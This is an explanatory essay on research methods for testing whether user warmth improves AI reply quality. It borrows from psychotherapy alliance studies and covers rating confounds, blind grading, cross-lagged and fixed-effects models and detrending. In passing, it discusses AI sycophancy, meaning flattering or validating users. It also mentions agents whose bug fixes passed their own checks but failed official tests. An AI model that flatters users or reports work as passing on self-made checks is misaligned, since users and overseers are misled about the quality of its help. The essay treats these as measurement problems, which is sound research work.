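The timing of a rating can mislead a study of rapport. Suppose a researcher asks users to rate a conversation after it ends and finds that those who said thank you gave higher ratings. Good replies could have caused both the thanks and the higher ratings, but saying thank you could also have raised the ratings. Collecting the rating before the user has a chance to say thank you would rule out the second explanation.

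### Politeness labels that include the outcome

The definition of warmth can also include part of the outcome. Shao and colleagues had an AI classifier label how the user addressed Claude in each conversation. It labeled 81.5% of conversations blunt, 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. Under the classifier's instructions, a user could count as polite for saying "please" or "thank you" or for expressing appreciation of the AI's outputs. The definition of "blunt" included not acknowledging those outputs at all.

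Suppose two people type exactly the same request. One gets a working spreadsheet formula and replies "brilliant, that's it". The other gets a broken formula and closes the window. The classifier would probably label the first person polite and the second blunt, even though they behaved identically until the model answered.

Because so few conversations count as polite, a small number of users who are polite only after a success can create a large gap in success rates. Suppose 4% of users are polite by habit, whatever the model does, and another 2% count as polite only because they praise a successful answer. If the model succeeds in 70% of all conversations, it will have succeeded in 80% of the polite ones and 69% of the others, an 11-point gap created by that 2%.

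Shao and colleagues used the label to describe how people talk to Claude, and it serves that purpose. Using it to predict whether polite users get better help would cause problems. To study that, a researcher should score the tone of each message separately and use only the messages that came before the reply being evaluated. The published data don't allow this because, to protect users' privacy, they contain only totals for groups of conversations.

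### One person rates both

A related problem arises when the same person fills in both questionnaires. Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Patients’ perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality*, asked 700 psychotherapy patients about their most recent session. The patients rated both their alliance with the therapist and how good the session had been. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, far above the 0.278 that Flückiger and colleagues found between alliance and therapy outcome.

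The comparison isn't quite fair, because a satisfying session is a different thing from recovery. But cheerful patients who rated everything higher would also have inflated the 0.74. To see how much this could matter, write the rating of the relationship as $r = R + m$ and the rating of the session as $q = Q + m$, where $R$ and $Q$ are what the questionnaires are supposed to measure and $m$ is the patient's mood. If $R$, $Q$ and $m$ are unrelated to one another, then

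$$\text{corr}(r, q) = \frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(r)\,\text{Var}(q)}}$$

If mood accounts for 40% of the variation in each rating, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.40 even if a good relationship has nothing to do with a good session. The usual check on a questionnaire is whether its items agree with one another, and those in the alliance questionnaire agreed very closely (0.95, where 1 is perfect). But this check won't detect the effect of mood, because a good mood raises all the items at once, which makes them agree even more.

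The two questionnaires also overlap in content. One alliance item, which begins "As a result of this session, I am clearer" and continues with ways to change, is about the session's results. The bond section of the alliance questionnaire doesn't include this item, and it had a lower correlation with session quality (0.63) than the section on the tasks of therapy (0.72). But 0.63 is still high, so the overlap can't be the main explanation.

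Users who rate a chatbot may also be tempted to mark everything up. In the Google DeepMind trial, the same people rated closeness, competence and usefulness right after each session. Their ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's replies were stayed flat, but should have risen too if users had simply become fonder of it and marked everything higher. This counts somewhat against that explanation, unless the appropriateness ratings were already too high to rise much. The flat ratings also make it less likely that the replies improved from day to day, although no independent grader checked them.

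### Kind wording can look like sycophancy

A grader other than the user can still confuse manner with substance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied this using Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The paper defines receptiveness as showing that one has understood another person's view, even if one completely disagrees with it, for example by acknowledging the view, hedging and pointing out areas of agreement.

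Isley and colleagues measured receptiveness and sycophancy in human and AI replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. They scored sycophancy with four existing yes-or-no measures, which cover validating the person, being indirect, accepting the person's framing and sounding positive. More receptive replies also scored as more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.64. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since validation and positivity are signs of both.

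They then had an AI model rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewrites were 1.50 standard deviations more receptive on average, and 97.9% kept the original verdict, but they scored substantially higher on sycophancy. Most of that rise must come from the wording, though a little could be a real increase in sycophancy, because a verdict can soften without flipping, say from "you behaved terribly" to "you made a mistake".

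The kinder wording also raised quality ratings. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites and rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For replies that AI models had written, the difference was only 0.13 points, perhaps because those were gentler to begin with.

These results matter if friendly users get friendlier replies, because a study could then find that users' warmth increases both quality and sycophancy when it changed only the phrasing of the replies. Isley and colleagues would still consider the phrasing important, since people also expected the poster to be more likely to listen to a receptive reply. But a study needs to score the phrasing and content of the model's answer separately. With these Reddit posts, the content score could record whether the reply said that the poster was in the wrong.

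### How to grade the replies

Better grading can keep the user's mood and manners out of the quality score, but it can't remove confounders. In the example with easy and hard tasks, warm users really do succeed more often, so even a perfectly accurate grader would find the same correlation.

The simplest way to keep warmth from affecting the measure of quality is to use an objective test. Mehtiyev and Assunção's tasks, for example, come with tests that run the repaired program and check whether the bug is gone. Someone other than the agent should write the tests, because on the twelve deceptively simple tasks, the agents' repairs passed their own checks but failed the official ones.

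Tests like these measure only part of helpfulness. They don't check whether an agent described its work honestly, and nobody can write such a test for a eulogy. Their results can also depend on more than output quality. In *Mind the Style*, the chatbot gave guidance but the participant had to give the answer, so the success rate reflects how well the two did together. A participant who likes the chatbot might pay more attention and do better with the same replies, which would be a benefit of rapport but not an improvement in output quality.

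Where no test exists, someone has to judge the replies. Users are a poor choice, partly because people often approve of a model that flatters them. Independent graders are better, provided they are *blind*, meaning they don't know whether a reply went to a warm user or a cool one. Shuffling the replies and hiding which model wrote them also helps.

Blinding fails if the graders read the whole conversation, because the user's next message often shows what they thought of the reply. Saito and colleagues compared how well models could detect a user's dissatisfaction from the reply alone and from the user's next message alone. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% with the reply and 25.9% with the next message, compared with 17.8% for guessing. Two smaller models trained for the task did about equally well with either. So an AI judge that sees the next message has a clue to the user's opinion that it might not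 have found in the reply.

Deleting the thanks and the insults would not remove this clue. One of their methods scored 20.0% with only the user's latest message and 32.8% with the one before it as well, so some of the signal is in how a person's writing changes. In one example, a user asks for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, gets one, and replies "SHORTER". A grader who saw that reply would know what the user thought of the bio.

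The safest course is to hide all of the user's messages from the graders, including the original request, since its tone could sway them too. The graders can instead read a neutral summary of what the user needed. The summary has to include anything that affects what a good answer would be, such as the user being a beginner. Otherwise the graders may mark down a simple explanation that was exactly right for that user. To recognise sycophancy, they also need to know what the user believes. The summary can state this without conveying the user's tone, as in "The user thinks the contract is valid."

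The replies can still reveal the user's tone, since a model is more likely to write "You're so welcome!" to a friendly user than to a rude one. Researchers can check for this by asking the graders, after they finish scoring, to guess which users were friendly. If the guesses are better than chance, an editor can cut the pleasantries from the replies and new graders can score the edited versions. But the pleasantries may be part of the help for a user who wanted comfort, so the uncut replies need a score too.

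## What is gained by measuring warmth first and quality later?

Hiding the user's tone from the graders makes the quality scores fairer, but it doesn't show whether users were warm before the good replies or because of them. The order of events can partly show this. If a user's message in turn 5 is unusually friendly and the reply to it is unusually good, that reply can't have caused the friendliness. But the replies in turns 1 to 4 could have, and they tend to resemble the fifth because the same model is usually still working on the same problem. So a researcher also has to compare users who had been getting equally good replies up to that point.

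Psychologists do this with a *lagged model*, a regression that predicts one variable from the earlier value of another while holding the first variable's own earlier value fixed. The *cross-lagged panel model* uses repeated measurements of the same people to run two of these regressions, one in each direction. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) mentions a review of 270 articles in which it made up more than 90% of the models for studying how two variables affect each other.

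### Two equations

In a therapy study, patients might fill in one questionnaire about the alliance ($A$) and another about their symptoms ($S$) at the same few sessions. The model predicts each score from both of the previous scores:

$$S_t = a_S + b_S S_{t-1} + c_S A_{t-1} + e_t$$

$$A_t = a_A + b_A A_{t-1} + c_A S_{t-1} + v_t$$

The $b$ coefficients measure persistence, since someone who was depressed last month is probably still somewhat depressed now. The intercepts $a_S$ and $a_A$ set the general level, and $e_t$ and $v_t$ are what the earlier scores don't predict. The cross-lagged coefficients $c_S$ and $c_A$ are the ones researchers care about.

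Suppose two patients both score 20 on a depression scale in week 4, but one rates the alliance ten points higher. If $c_S$ is -0.1, the model predicts that she will score one point lower than the other at the next measurement. Any improvement before week 4 no longer adds to the alliance's estimated effect, because both patients start from 20.

This deals with much of Klein's objection that early improvement can make the alliance look more powerful than it is, but not all of it. Even when the last score is held fixed, patients can have different trends. A patient whose score has fallen from 35 to 20 may still be improving, while one who has been at 20 all along may stay there. If improvement strengthens the alliance, the first patient will probably have both the better alliance and the better later scores, even if the alliance has no effect.

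In a conversation with a model, the equations become

$$W_t = a_W + b_W W_{t-1} + c_W Q_{t-1} + v_t$$

$$Q_t = a_Q + b_Q Q_{t-1} + c_Q W_t + e_t$$

The equation for quality uses $W_t$, where the therapy version would use $W_{t-1}$. Patients fill in both questionnaires at about the same time, so neither score clearly comes first. But a user's message always comes before the reply to it, so using $W_{t-1}$ here would leave out the message that the model was answering.

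If the equations include everything that matters, $c_Q$ measures the forward effect and $c_W$ the reverse effect. The regression on Chatbot Arena data was a rough version of the warmth equation, with hostility in place of warmth and apologies in place of quality.

### Calculating the coefficient

When all the variables are standardised (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), three correlations are enough to calculate $c_Q$. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)*, give the general formula, which for a chat is

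$$c_Q = \frac{r(W_t, Q_t) - r(W_t, Q_{t-1})\, r(Q_{t-1}, Q_t)}{1 - r(W_t, Q_{t-1})^2}$$

Suppose warmth has a correlation of 0.30 with the quality of the reply that follows and 0.40 with the quality of the reply before it, and the quality of one reply has a correlation of 0.50 with the quality of the next. Then

$$c_Q = \frac{0.30 - 0.40 \times 0.50}{1 - 0.40^2} = \frac{0.10}{0.84} \approx 0.12$$

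The product 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 is the correlation that warmth and the next reply would have if the previous reply were their only connection. The formula subtracts this product from the observed correlation of 0.30 and rescales the difference. So among users whose previous replies were equally good, a message that is one standard deviation warmer comes before a reply that is 0.12 standard deviations better. Someone who looked only at the observed correlation would have thought the effect was two and a half times as large.

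The adjustment can also remove the association or reverse it. If the correlation between warmth and the next reply were 0.20, the coefficient would be zero, and if the correlation were 0.15, the coefficient would be about -0.06.

### How lagged models changed the alliance debate

Some therapists believe that a good alliance is therapeutic in itself, while others see it as a by-product of treatment that works. *Is the Alliance Really Therapeutic?* (Zilcha-Mano, 2017) points out that for many years both sides used the same correlation to support their case. Lagged studies provided evidence that could distinguish the two views.

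The early results favoured the by-product view. In DeRubeis and Feeley's study of 25 depressed patients, improvement came before a good alliance rather than after it. Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999), in *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change*, tried to replicate this with another 25 patients. Raters listened to tapes of each patient's second session and two later sessions, without knowing which session they were hearing or how the patient had done.

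The alliance in session 2 did not significantly predict later improvement, and the correlation was negative, at -0.27. Earlier improvement correlated at 0.39 with the alliance in weeks 7 to 9, just short of significance, but at only 0.15 in weeks 10 to 12. The therapist's use of concrete, problem-focused techniques in session 2 did predict later improvement.

By weeks 7 to 9, the patients had made 81% of their total improvement. Klein's objection therefore applies to any study that correlates the alliance at that stage with total improvement. Feeley and colleagues list several studies that measured the alliance partway through treatment.

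However, a study of only 25 patients would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.28, about the average that Flückiger and colleagues later found, almost three times out of four. Small choices in the analysis could also change the answer. Two papers analysed the same sample of older adults with depression. One controlled for improvement up to session 10 and found that one aspect of the alliance, the patient's commitment, predicted the outcome. The other controlled for improvement up to session 5 and found no significant effect of the alliance.

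Later researchers used larger samples and measured both variables several times. Zilcha-Mano, Dinger and colleagues (2014), in *Does Alliance Predict Symptoms Throughout Treatment*, followed 149 patients with depression who received psychotherapy, an antidepressant or a placebo, and measured them in weeks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Xu and Tracey (2015), in *Reciprocal Influence Model of Working Alliance and Therapeutic Outcome*, studied 638 clients of trainee therapists at a university clinic, who filled in both questionnaires before every session from the third onwards. Their model is closely related to the cross-lagged model and predicts the change from each session to the next. Beierl and colleagues' *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* covers 230 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with the alliance rated by both patients and therapists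 after sessions 1, 3 and 5.

Negative numbers in the table mean that a better alliance goes with fewer symptoms.

| Study | Patients in the analysis | Alliance to later symptoms | Symptoms to later alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilcha-Mano and colleagues | 149 | -0.05 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Xu and Tracey | 638 | about -0.20 | about -0.20 |
| Beierl and colleagues, patients' ratings | 185 | -0.06 (not significant) | -0.05 (not significant) |
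| Beierl and colleagues, therapists' ratings | 213 | -0.13 | -0.12 |

The top row is in questionnaire points and the other rows are standardised, so the size of its numbers can't be compared with theirs. A patient in the 149-person study who rated the alliance ten points higher would score about half a point lower on the depression scale at the next measurement.

These results make it hard to argue that the alliance is only a by-product. The evidence for the reverse effect is less clear. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues found none, but with a standard error of 0.07, they could have missed a small one. Xu and Tracey found that adding either direction to a model that already included the other improved its fit, and that the two effects were about equally strong. They cite the 149-patient study as earlier evidence of effects in both directions, although it found only one. Falkenström, Granström and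 Holmqvist found both in very brief therapy, with a median of four sessions.

Some of the disagreement may come from who did the rating. Xu and Tracey's clients rated both the alliance and their symptoms, so a bad week could have affected both scores. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues avoided this by having clinicians rate the depression. In the PTSD study, the significant results came from the model in which therapists rated the alliance and patients rated their symptoms, so the patients' moods can't easily explain them.

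Yet therapists' ratings did worse in *Therapist-reported alliance*, which used the same 149 patients with depression and found that earlier symptoms mainly explained why those ratings predicted the outcome. Beierl and colleagues are not sure why therapists' ratings worked better in their study, but they note that many patients gave scores near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for predicting outcomes.

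Newer studies have mixed results on the reverse effect, that of symptoms on the later alliance. *Reciprocal Dynamics of Therapeutic Alliance and Depressive Symptoms* (2025) found effects in both directions among hospital inpatients. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026) reports a trial of online therapy in which some patients received feedback written by AI. Among 86 patients who received feedback from an AI or a human, a stronger alliance predicted fewer symptoms in the next phase of treatment (-0.11 questionnaire points), but symptoms did not significantly predict the later alliance. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers randomised the source of the feedback but not the alliance.

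### How long should the lag be?

A cross-lagged coefficient describes one particular interval, and the same process can produce very different coefficients at different intervals. Suppose that from one session to the next, the alliance and the symptoms each keep 90% of their distance from the average, and each extra point of alliance also lowers symptoms by 0.05 points at the next session. There is no reverse effect. The alliance today then lowers symptoms $k$ sessions later by

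$$k \times 0.05 \times 0.9^{k-1}$$

The factor $k$ appears because a better alliance keeps lowering symptoms at every session while it lasts, and the other factor appears because the alliance and its effect on symptoms gradually fade. The effect is 0.05 after one session, 0.19 after ten and 0.03 after forty. Three teams that measured patients at these intervals could therefore disagree about the size of the effect even though all their estimates were correct.

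*Continuous-time models* are designed to solve this problem. They estimate how fast each variable is changing at every moment, given the current level of both, and use those rates to calculate the coefficient for any interval. *Intraindividual dynamics between alliance and symptom severity in long-term psychotherapy* (Volz, Jennissen and colleagues, 2021) applied one to 650 patients at a German clinic, who filled in questionnaires every fifth session for up to 100 weekly sessions. The effects in both directions grew with the interval and were strongest at about 40 sessions, where the coefficient was -0.47 from symptoms to alliance and -0.19 from alliance to symptoms.

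That reverse effect is more than twice the size of the forward effect, whereas Xu and Tracey found them about equal from one session to the next. The studies also differ in their patients, therapists and length of treatment, so the interval may not fully explain this difference. The peak at 40 sessions needs some caution because the average therapy lasted 41 sessions, and only patients with longer treatments could provide direct evidence about such a long interval. For the rest, the result depends on the shape the model assumes.

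*DTVEM-RE* (2026) explains that continuous-time models assume that effects decay exponentially. Methods that search over many lags without assuming a shape can also find delayed effects and second peaks. *Using Instrumental Variables to Measure Causation over Time in Cross-Lagged Panel Models* (2024) points out that a continuous-time model still needs measurements frequent enough to capture the process.

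Some processes are much faster than therapy. *Time to Intervene* (2021) estimated how feelings such as fatigue, irritation and self-doubt affect one another, and most effects peaked after 30 to 90 minutes. The ranking of some effects changed with the interval between measurements, and the effect of self-doubt on irritation changed sign. A researcher who chooses the wrong interval can therefore get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size.

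For chats, a lag of one turn is the natural starting point, but it would miss several plausible effects. A user who reacts patiently to a mistake in turn 3 may then explain background that only becomes useful in turn 7. Sycophancy can be delayed too. If a friendly exchange makes a model less likely to correct the user, this won't show until the user says something wrong, which might not happen for another ten turns.

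To estimate the effect of $W_3$ on $Q_7$, a researcher should hold $Q_2$ fixed but leave out $Q_3$ to $Q_6$. Warmth in turn 3 may improve the seventh reply by improving replies 3 to 6, and holding their quality fixed would remove that part of the effect. Adding earlier messages to the ordinary one-turn equation has the same problem, because that equation always holds $Q_{t-1}$ fixed.

The model receives the same text whether the user took ten seconds or a whole lunch break to write it, but the user's annoyance may fade during a longer delay. An analysis of how output quality affects later warmth should therefore record the time between a reply and the user's next message.

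### What the order of events can't rule out

Even with the right lag, a user's warmth can come before a good reply and predict it without helping to cause it. One reason is that lasting differences between people can affect both. In a commentary on *The longitudinal impact of emotional intelligence and psychological empowerment*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) give an example in which a common cause produces a cross-lagged coefficient of 0.33 although neither variable affects the other.

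The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose skilled users are friendlier and get better replies in every turn, so that $W_t$, $Q_{t-1}$ and $Q_t$ all correlate at 0.50 with one another. The formula then gives a coefficient of (0.50 - 0.25) / (1 - 0.25), or 0.33. Controlling for the previous reply's quality doesn't fully control for skill, because one reply is a poor measure of it. The warmth of the new message gives a little more information about the user's skill, so it helps predict the quality of the next reply.

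*The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (2026) proves a general version of this. When one variable has no effect on the other within a person, the cross-lagged model will usually estimate one anyway, unless the two variables are related in the same way between people as within them. Beierl and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients may partly reflect lasting differences between patients. The usual remedy is to give each person their own baseline, called a random intercept.

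People also act on what they expect to happen. In the PTSD study, therapists gave lower alliance ratings to patients who dwelt on their trauma, but those patients did not give lower ratings themselves. Beierl and colleagues suggest that the therapists may have recognised this habit as a bad sign. If so, their ratings predicted later symptoms partly because the therapists already expected a worse outcome. Similarly, a chat user who writes "thanks in advance, this should be an easy one" is warm before the reply, but the easy task explains both the warmth and the good reply.

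A random intercept wouldn't help with that message, because the task may be easy only in that turn. *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) makes the general point that models that separate out stable differences do not remove confounders that change over time. Such confounders may be the most serious problem for chats, because the user's tone and the new request arrive in the same message.

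Suppose a developer spends five turns on a bug, finally fixes it, and in turn 6 cheerfully asks for a summary of the changes. Almost any model can write that summary. Controlling for the quality of the fifth reply, which was about the bug, doesn't adjust for how easy the sixth request is. A researcher would need to score the difficulty of each new request separately and add that score to the equation, and difficulty labels tend to contain errors.

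The last problem is error in measuring the earlier quality, which could explain the whole coefficient of 0.12 in the worked example. Suppose warmth has no effect on the replies. The true quality of one reply correlates at 0.75 with the true quality of the next, and users write more warmly after good replies, so the true quality of a reply correlates at 0.49 with the warmth of the next message. With perfect grading, warmth would correlate at 0.49 × 0.75, or 0.37, with the quality of the next reply. The quality of the previous reply would account for all of that correlation, so the coefficient for warmth would be zero.

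Now suppose that a third of the variation in the grades is random error. This multiplies the correlation between warmth and a grade by $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82, and the correlation between two grades by 2/3. The three correlations become

- 0.49 × 0.82 = 0.40 between warmth and the grade of the previous reply
- 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 between the grades of the two replies
- 0.37 × 0.82 = 0.30 between warmth and the grade of the next reply

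These are the correlations from the worked example, and they give warmth a coefficient of 0.12 even though it has no effect. The user saw the real reply, while the researcher has only a noisy grade for it. Warmth therefore contains some information about the previous reply that the grade missed, and that information helps predict the next one. An error of one third is plausible. Feeley and colleagues combined two trained raters' scores for each session, and their alliance scores still had a reliability of only 0.66.

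Sorjonen and colleagues think that errors like this, together with lasting differences between people, explain many published lagged effects. In eight studies of 3,703 young people, lonelier people had more social anxiety later on when their earlier anxiety was held fixed (0.12), which suggests that loneliness increases anxiety. But they also had more anxiety earlier when their later anxiety was held fixed (0.35). By the same reasoning, this suggests that loneliness reduces anxiety, since lonelier people's anxiety had fallen further to reach the same level. A model with no effects in either direction predicts both results. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin say of a similar reanalysis that a good fit shows only that the data don't establish the effects, not that the effects are absent.

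Running the equation backwards is a weaker check for chats. The user writes after seeing the previous reply, so the reverse effect alone would make $W_t$ predict $Q_{t-1}$ with $Q_t$ held fixed, whether or not warmth also has a forward effect. Reducing the error is more useful. The researcher can use an objective test of the replies if one exists, or otherwise have two graders score every reply independently. The correlation between the graders' scores shows roughly how much of the variation is random error, and the researcher can then correct the three correlations before calculating the coefficient.

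## What is gained by comparing each person with themselves?

Better grading reduces random error in the quality scores, but it does nothing about lasting differences between users, which gave warmth a false coefficient of 0.33 in the example of skilled, friendly users. Scores like theirs arise if each user $i$ has a stable level of skill, $T_i$, and everything else is chance:

$$W_{it} = T_i + u_{it}, \qquad Q_{it} = T_i + e_{it}$$

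If skill and the two chance terms all have the same variance, any two of a user's scores correlate at 0.5, even though no turn affects any other. Controlling for more earlier replies reduces this spurious association only slowly. With $n$ earlier replies held fixed, the coefficient for warmth is $1/(n+2)$, which is 0.33 for one reply and still 0.09 for nine.

Real data easily produce false effects like this. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the cross-lagged model on randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, all with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. The model found a significant effect in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Models that allowed for stable traits found fewer significant effects.

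### Subtracting each person's average

The simplest cure is *person-mean centring*, which means subtracting each person's own average from each of their scores. Here are two users over four turns, with made-up scores:

| | Warmth | Quality | Average of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled user | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 7 |
| Unskilled user | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 |

Across all eight turns, warmth and quality correlate at 0.5. Subtracting each user's own averages leaves both users with warmth scores of -1, -1, 1, 1 and quality scores of -1, 1, -1, 1, which have a correlation of zero. The skilled user is friendlier and gets better replies, but neither user gets better replies in their own friendlier turns.

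Economists usually call this method *fixed effects*. It starts from an equation in which every person has their own intercept, $\alpha_i$, and then subtracts the person's averages (marked with bars) from both sides:

$$Q_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta W_{it} + e_{it}$$

$$Q_{it} - \bar{Q}_i = \beta\,(W_{it} - \bar{W}_i) + (e_{it} - \bar{e}_i)$$

Each person's intercept is the same in every turn, so comparing them with themselves removes it, along with everything else about them that stays constant and has a constant effect, even if the researcher never measured or thought of it. Falkenström, Finkel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Models of Individual Change in Psychotherapy Process Research* that in therapy this also covers the therapist and the clinic. For a chat user, it would cover typing habits, native language and, if they never switch, which model they use.

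Many psychologists use a version that keeps both comparisons:

$$Q_{it} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_B \bar{W}_i + \gamma_W (W_{it} - \bar{W}_i) + u_i + e_{it}$$

Here $\gamma_B$ compares different people, $\gamma_W$ compares one person's better and worse moments, and $u_i$ is what remains of the lasting differences. For the two users in the table, $\gamma_B$ is 1 and $\gamma_W$ is 0. The two coefficients can even have opposite signs. In Usami's example, a hard exercise session can trigger a heart attack, although people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks.

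Centring removes the confounders, but it also removes any effect of being a habitually polite person. A user who says thank you in every message never departs from their own average, so they contribute nothing to the estimate of $\gamma_W$.

### Why short series cause trouble

A personal average based on a few turns partly reflects luck in those turns, which can create new errors. One such error arises when reply quality affects the user's warmth, rather than the other way around. Suppose conversations last two turns and the quality of each reply is pure chance, unaffected by warmth. For every point by which the first reply beats the average, the user's second message is half a point warmer.

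A user who gets a lucky first reply becomes warmer in turn 2, just as the quality of the replies falls back to normal. Warmth therefore tends to rise when quality falls. If the chance variation in warmth is as large as that in quality, the fixed-effects estimate is -0.22, so being friendly appears to make the replies worse. The bias shrinks as conversations get longer. The standard fixed-effects model assumes that there are no such reactions, as *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) points out.

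Centring also distorts estimates of persistence. A person's deviations from their own average must add up to zero, so a high score in one session has to be balanced by lower ones elsewhere. Even if the scores are independent, the deviations correlate at $-1/(k-1)$ when there are $k$ measurements, which is -0.25 for five sessions and -0.05 for twenty-one. A lagged model estimated from centred scores will therefore underestimate how persistent people's states are, and it won't control properly for the previous score.

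Falkenström and colleagues show how much this can matter, using data from patients in counselling or psychotherapy in Swedish primary care. The patients reported their symptoms before each session and rated the alliance after it, so each rating came before the next symptom score. Without the previous symptom score in the model, each extra point of alliance went with a symptom score 1.32 points lower at the next session. Adding the previous score in the ordinary way reduced this difference to 0.89 and gave an estimate of 0.21 for the persistence of symptoms. A method designed to avoid the bias gave estimates of 1.30 and 0.33.

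The better method estimates each person's baseline together with the lagged effects, instead of first computing it as an average. *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data* reports simulations in which a cross-lagged model with fixed effects protected against bias from reverse causation under a wide range of conditions, while conventional models didn't.

### The random-intercept model

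In psychology, the most popular model of this kind comes from Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*. The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* splits each score into three parts:

$$W_{it} = \mu^W_t + I^W_i + w_{it}, \qquad Q_{it} = \mu^Q_t + I^Q_i + q_{it}$$

The first part, $\mu_t$, is the average for everyone in turn $t$. The second, $I_i$, is the person's lasting distance from that average, and the small letters are temporary deviations from the person's own usual level. The lagged equations then use only the temporary deviations:

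$$w_{it} = b_W w_{i,t-1} + c_W q_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

$$q_{it} = b_Q q_{i,t-1} + c_Q w_{it} + e_{it}$$

As before, the chat version uses $w_{it}$ where the original would use $w_{i,t-1}$. Unlike in the ordinary lagged model, the forward effect $c_Q$ now estimates how much better the reply is when a user is warmer than that user's own norm.

Statistical software can separate the lasting part from the temporary part because they affect the correlations between turns differently. A stable trait makes turns 1 and 10 correlate as strongly as turns 1 and 2, while a passing mood makes the correlation weaken as the turns get further apart. Detecting that change requires at least three measurements. Of the 270 articles in the review that Usami mentions, 39% had only two, which is too few to fit this model.

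Usami estimated how much of the variation among Tokyo adolescents came from lasting differences between them, using measurements at ages 10, 12 and 14. At age 10, these differences accounted for about 25% of the variation in depressive symptoms, 55% in sleep duration and 75% in body mass index. The larger this share, the more the results of the two cross-lagged models are likely to differ. In data on 4,671 American adolescents, the two models' estimates of the effects between seeing smoking in films and smoking differed in size, significance and sign.

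Removing stable differences makes measurement error a bigger problem. Suppose half of the variation in quality grades comes from stable differences, a third from real changes between turns and a sixth from grading error. Once the stable half is removed, error makes up a third of what remains, the same level that produced a false coefficient of 0.12 in the previous section's example. An older model, STARTS, separates out measurement error as well. It needs at least four measurements, and Usami notes that reliable estimates may take about ten.

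### What happens within patients

*The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis and the largest within-person study of the alliance. The researchers obtained session-by-session data or results from 17 studies in nine countries, with 5,350 patients, and ran the same analysis on every study. The analysis covered the first seven sessions and measured each score against the patient's own average.

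| | Within-patient effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance to symptoms at the next session | -0.065 | -0.092 to -0.038 |
| Symptoms before a session to alliance after it | -0.148 | -0.215 to -0.081 |

Both estimates are in units of the patient's own standard deviations and control for the previous value of the outcome. If a patient's depression score typically varies by four points from session to session, an alliance one standard deviation above her norm would predict a score about a quarter of a point lower at the next session.

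The evidence suggests that the alliance and symptoms affect each other, even after removing stable differences between patients. The effect of symptoms on the alliance looks more than twice as large as the reverse, but Flückiger and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers, because symptoms had about 50 minutes to affect the alliance rating, while the alliance had about a week to affect symptoms.

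The alliance also had a stronger effect in patients who generally had good alliances and a weaker effect in those with more severe symptoms, and estimates differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Patients also rated both variables, so a bad week could affect both ratings. Centring can't remove that effect, because a bad week isn't a stable trait.

Patients provided data from only five sessions on average, so the problems of short series are relevant. If milder symptoms improve the alliance, centring biases the estimate against finding that the alliance helps, so -0.065 may understate the effect. But the analysis had no term for time, which could have made the effect look too large.

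### Does detrending remove a confounder or the effect?

Most patients improve during therapy, and many also come to trust their therapist more. Suppose a patient's alliance ratings over five sessions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while her symptom scores are 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16. Centring, which subtracts her own average from each score, leaves a perfect negative correlation between the two. Any two things that change steadily over the same weeks would also be perfectly correlated.

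*Detrending* removes such trends. The researcher adds a line for each person, usually a straight one, to the equation for symptoms and tests whether a better alliance than usual predicts symptoms below that line. In the Swedish data, this reduced the alliance's effect from -1.32 to -0.47, a drop of 64%. In the model that also included previous symptoms, the effect fell from -1.30 to -0.39. Both smaller effects were still statistically significant.

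*Reevaluating the Alliance–Outcome Relationship in the Early Sessions of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* combined two studies of depression, with 191 patients in total. In the main within-person analysis, the alliance predicted later symptoms and symptoms predicted the later alliance, but neither relationship was significant after detrending. The paper concludes that the alliance plays at most a small role in improving outcomes in this kind of therapy. It also notes that most of the variation in alliance scores was between patients, which left little within-person variation to analyze. A study of 191 patients could easily miss an effect the size of the one in the meta-analysis, so this result doesn't show that the effect is zero.

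The drop has two possible interpretations. The first is that detrending removes a confounder. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people usually grow more comfortable with someone they see every week. If these trends have separate causes, or a common cause such as the patient's openness, an analysis that ignores them will count improvement that would have happened anyway as an effect of the alliance.

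The other interpretation is that detrending removes the effect itself. If a good session reduces symptoms a little, and feeling better strengthens the alliance, the two will improve together for weeks. The patient's straight-line trend is then the sum of many small effects, and subtracting it removes them. Falkenström and colleagues took this view of their own data in 2017. They recommended reporting the results without detrending, then checking whether the effect remained after detrending.

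The example patient's scores fit either interpretation equally well, and detrending leaves nothing to analyse. An untreated control group could show how much people improve on their own, but not how the alliance would have developed, because a patient without a therapist has no alliance.

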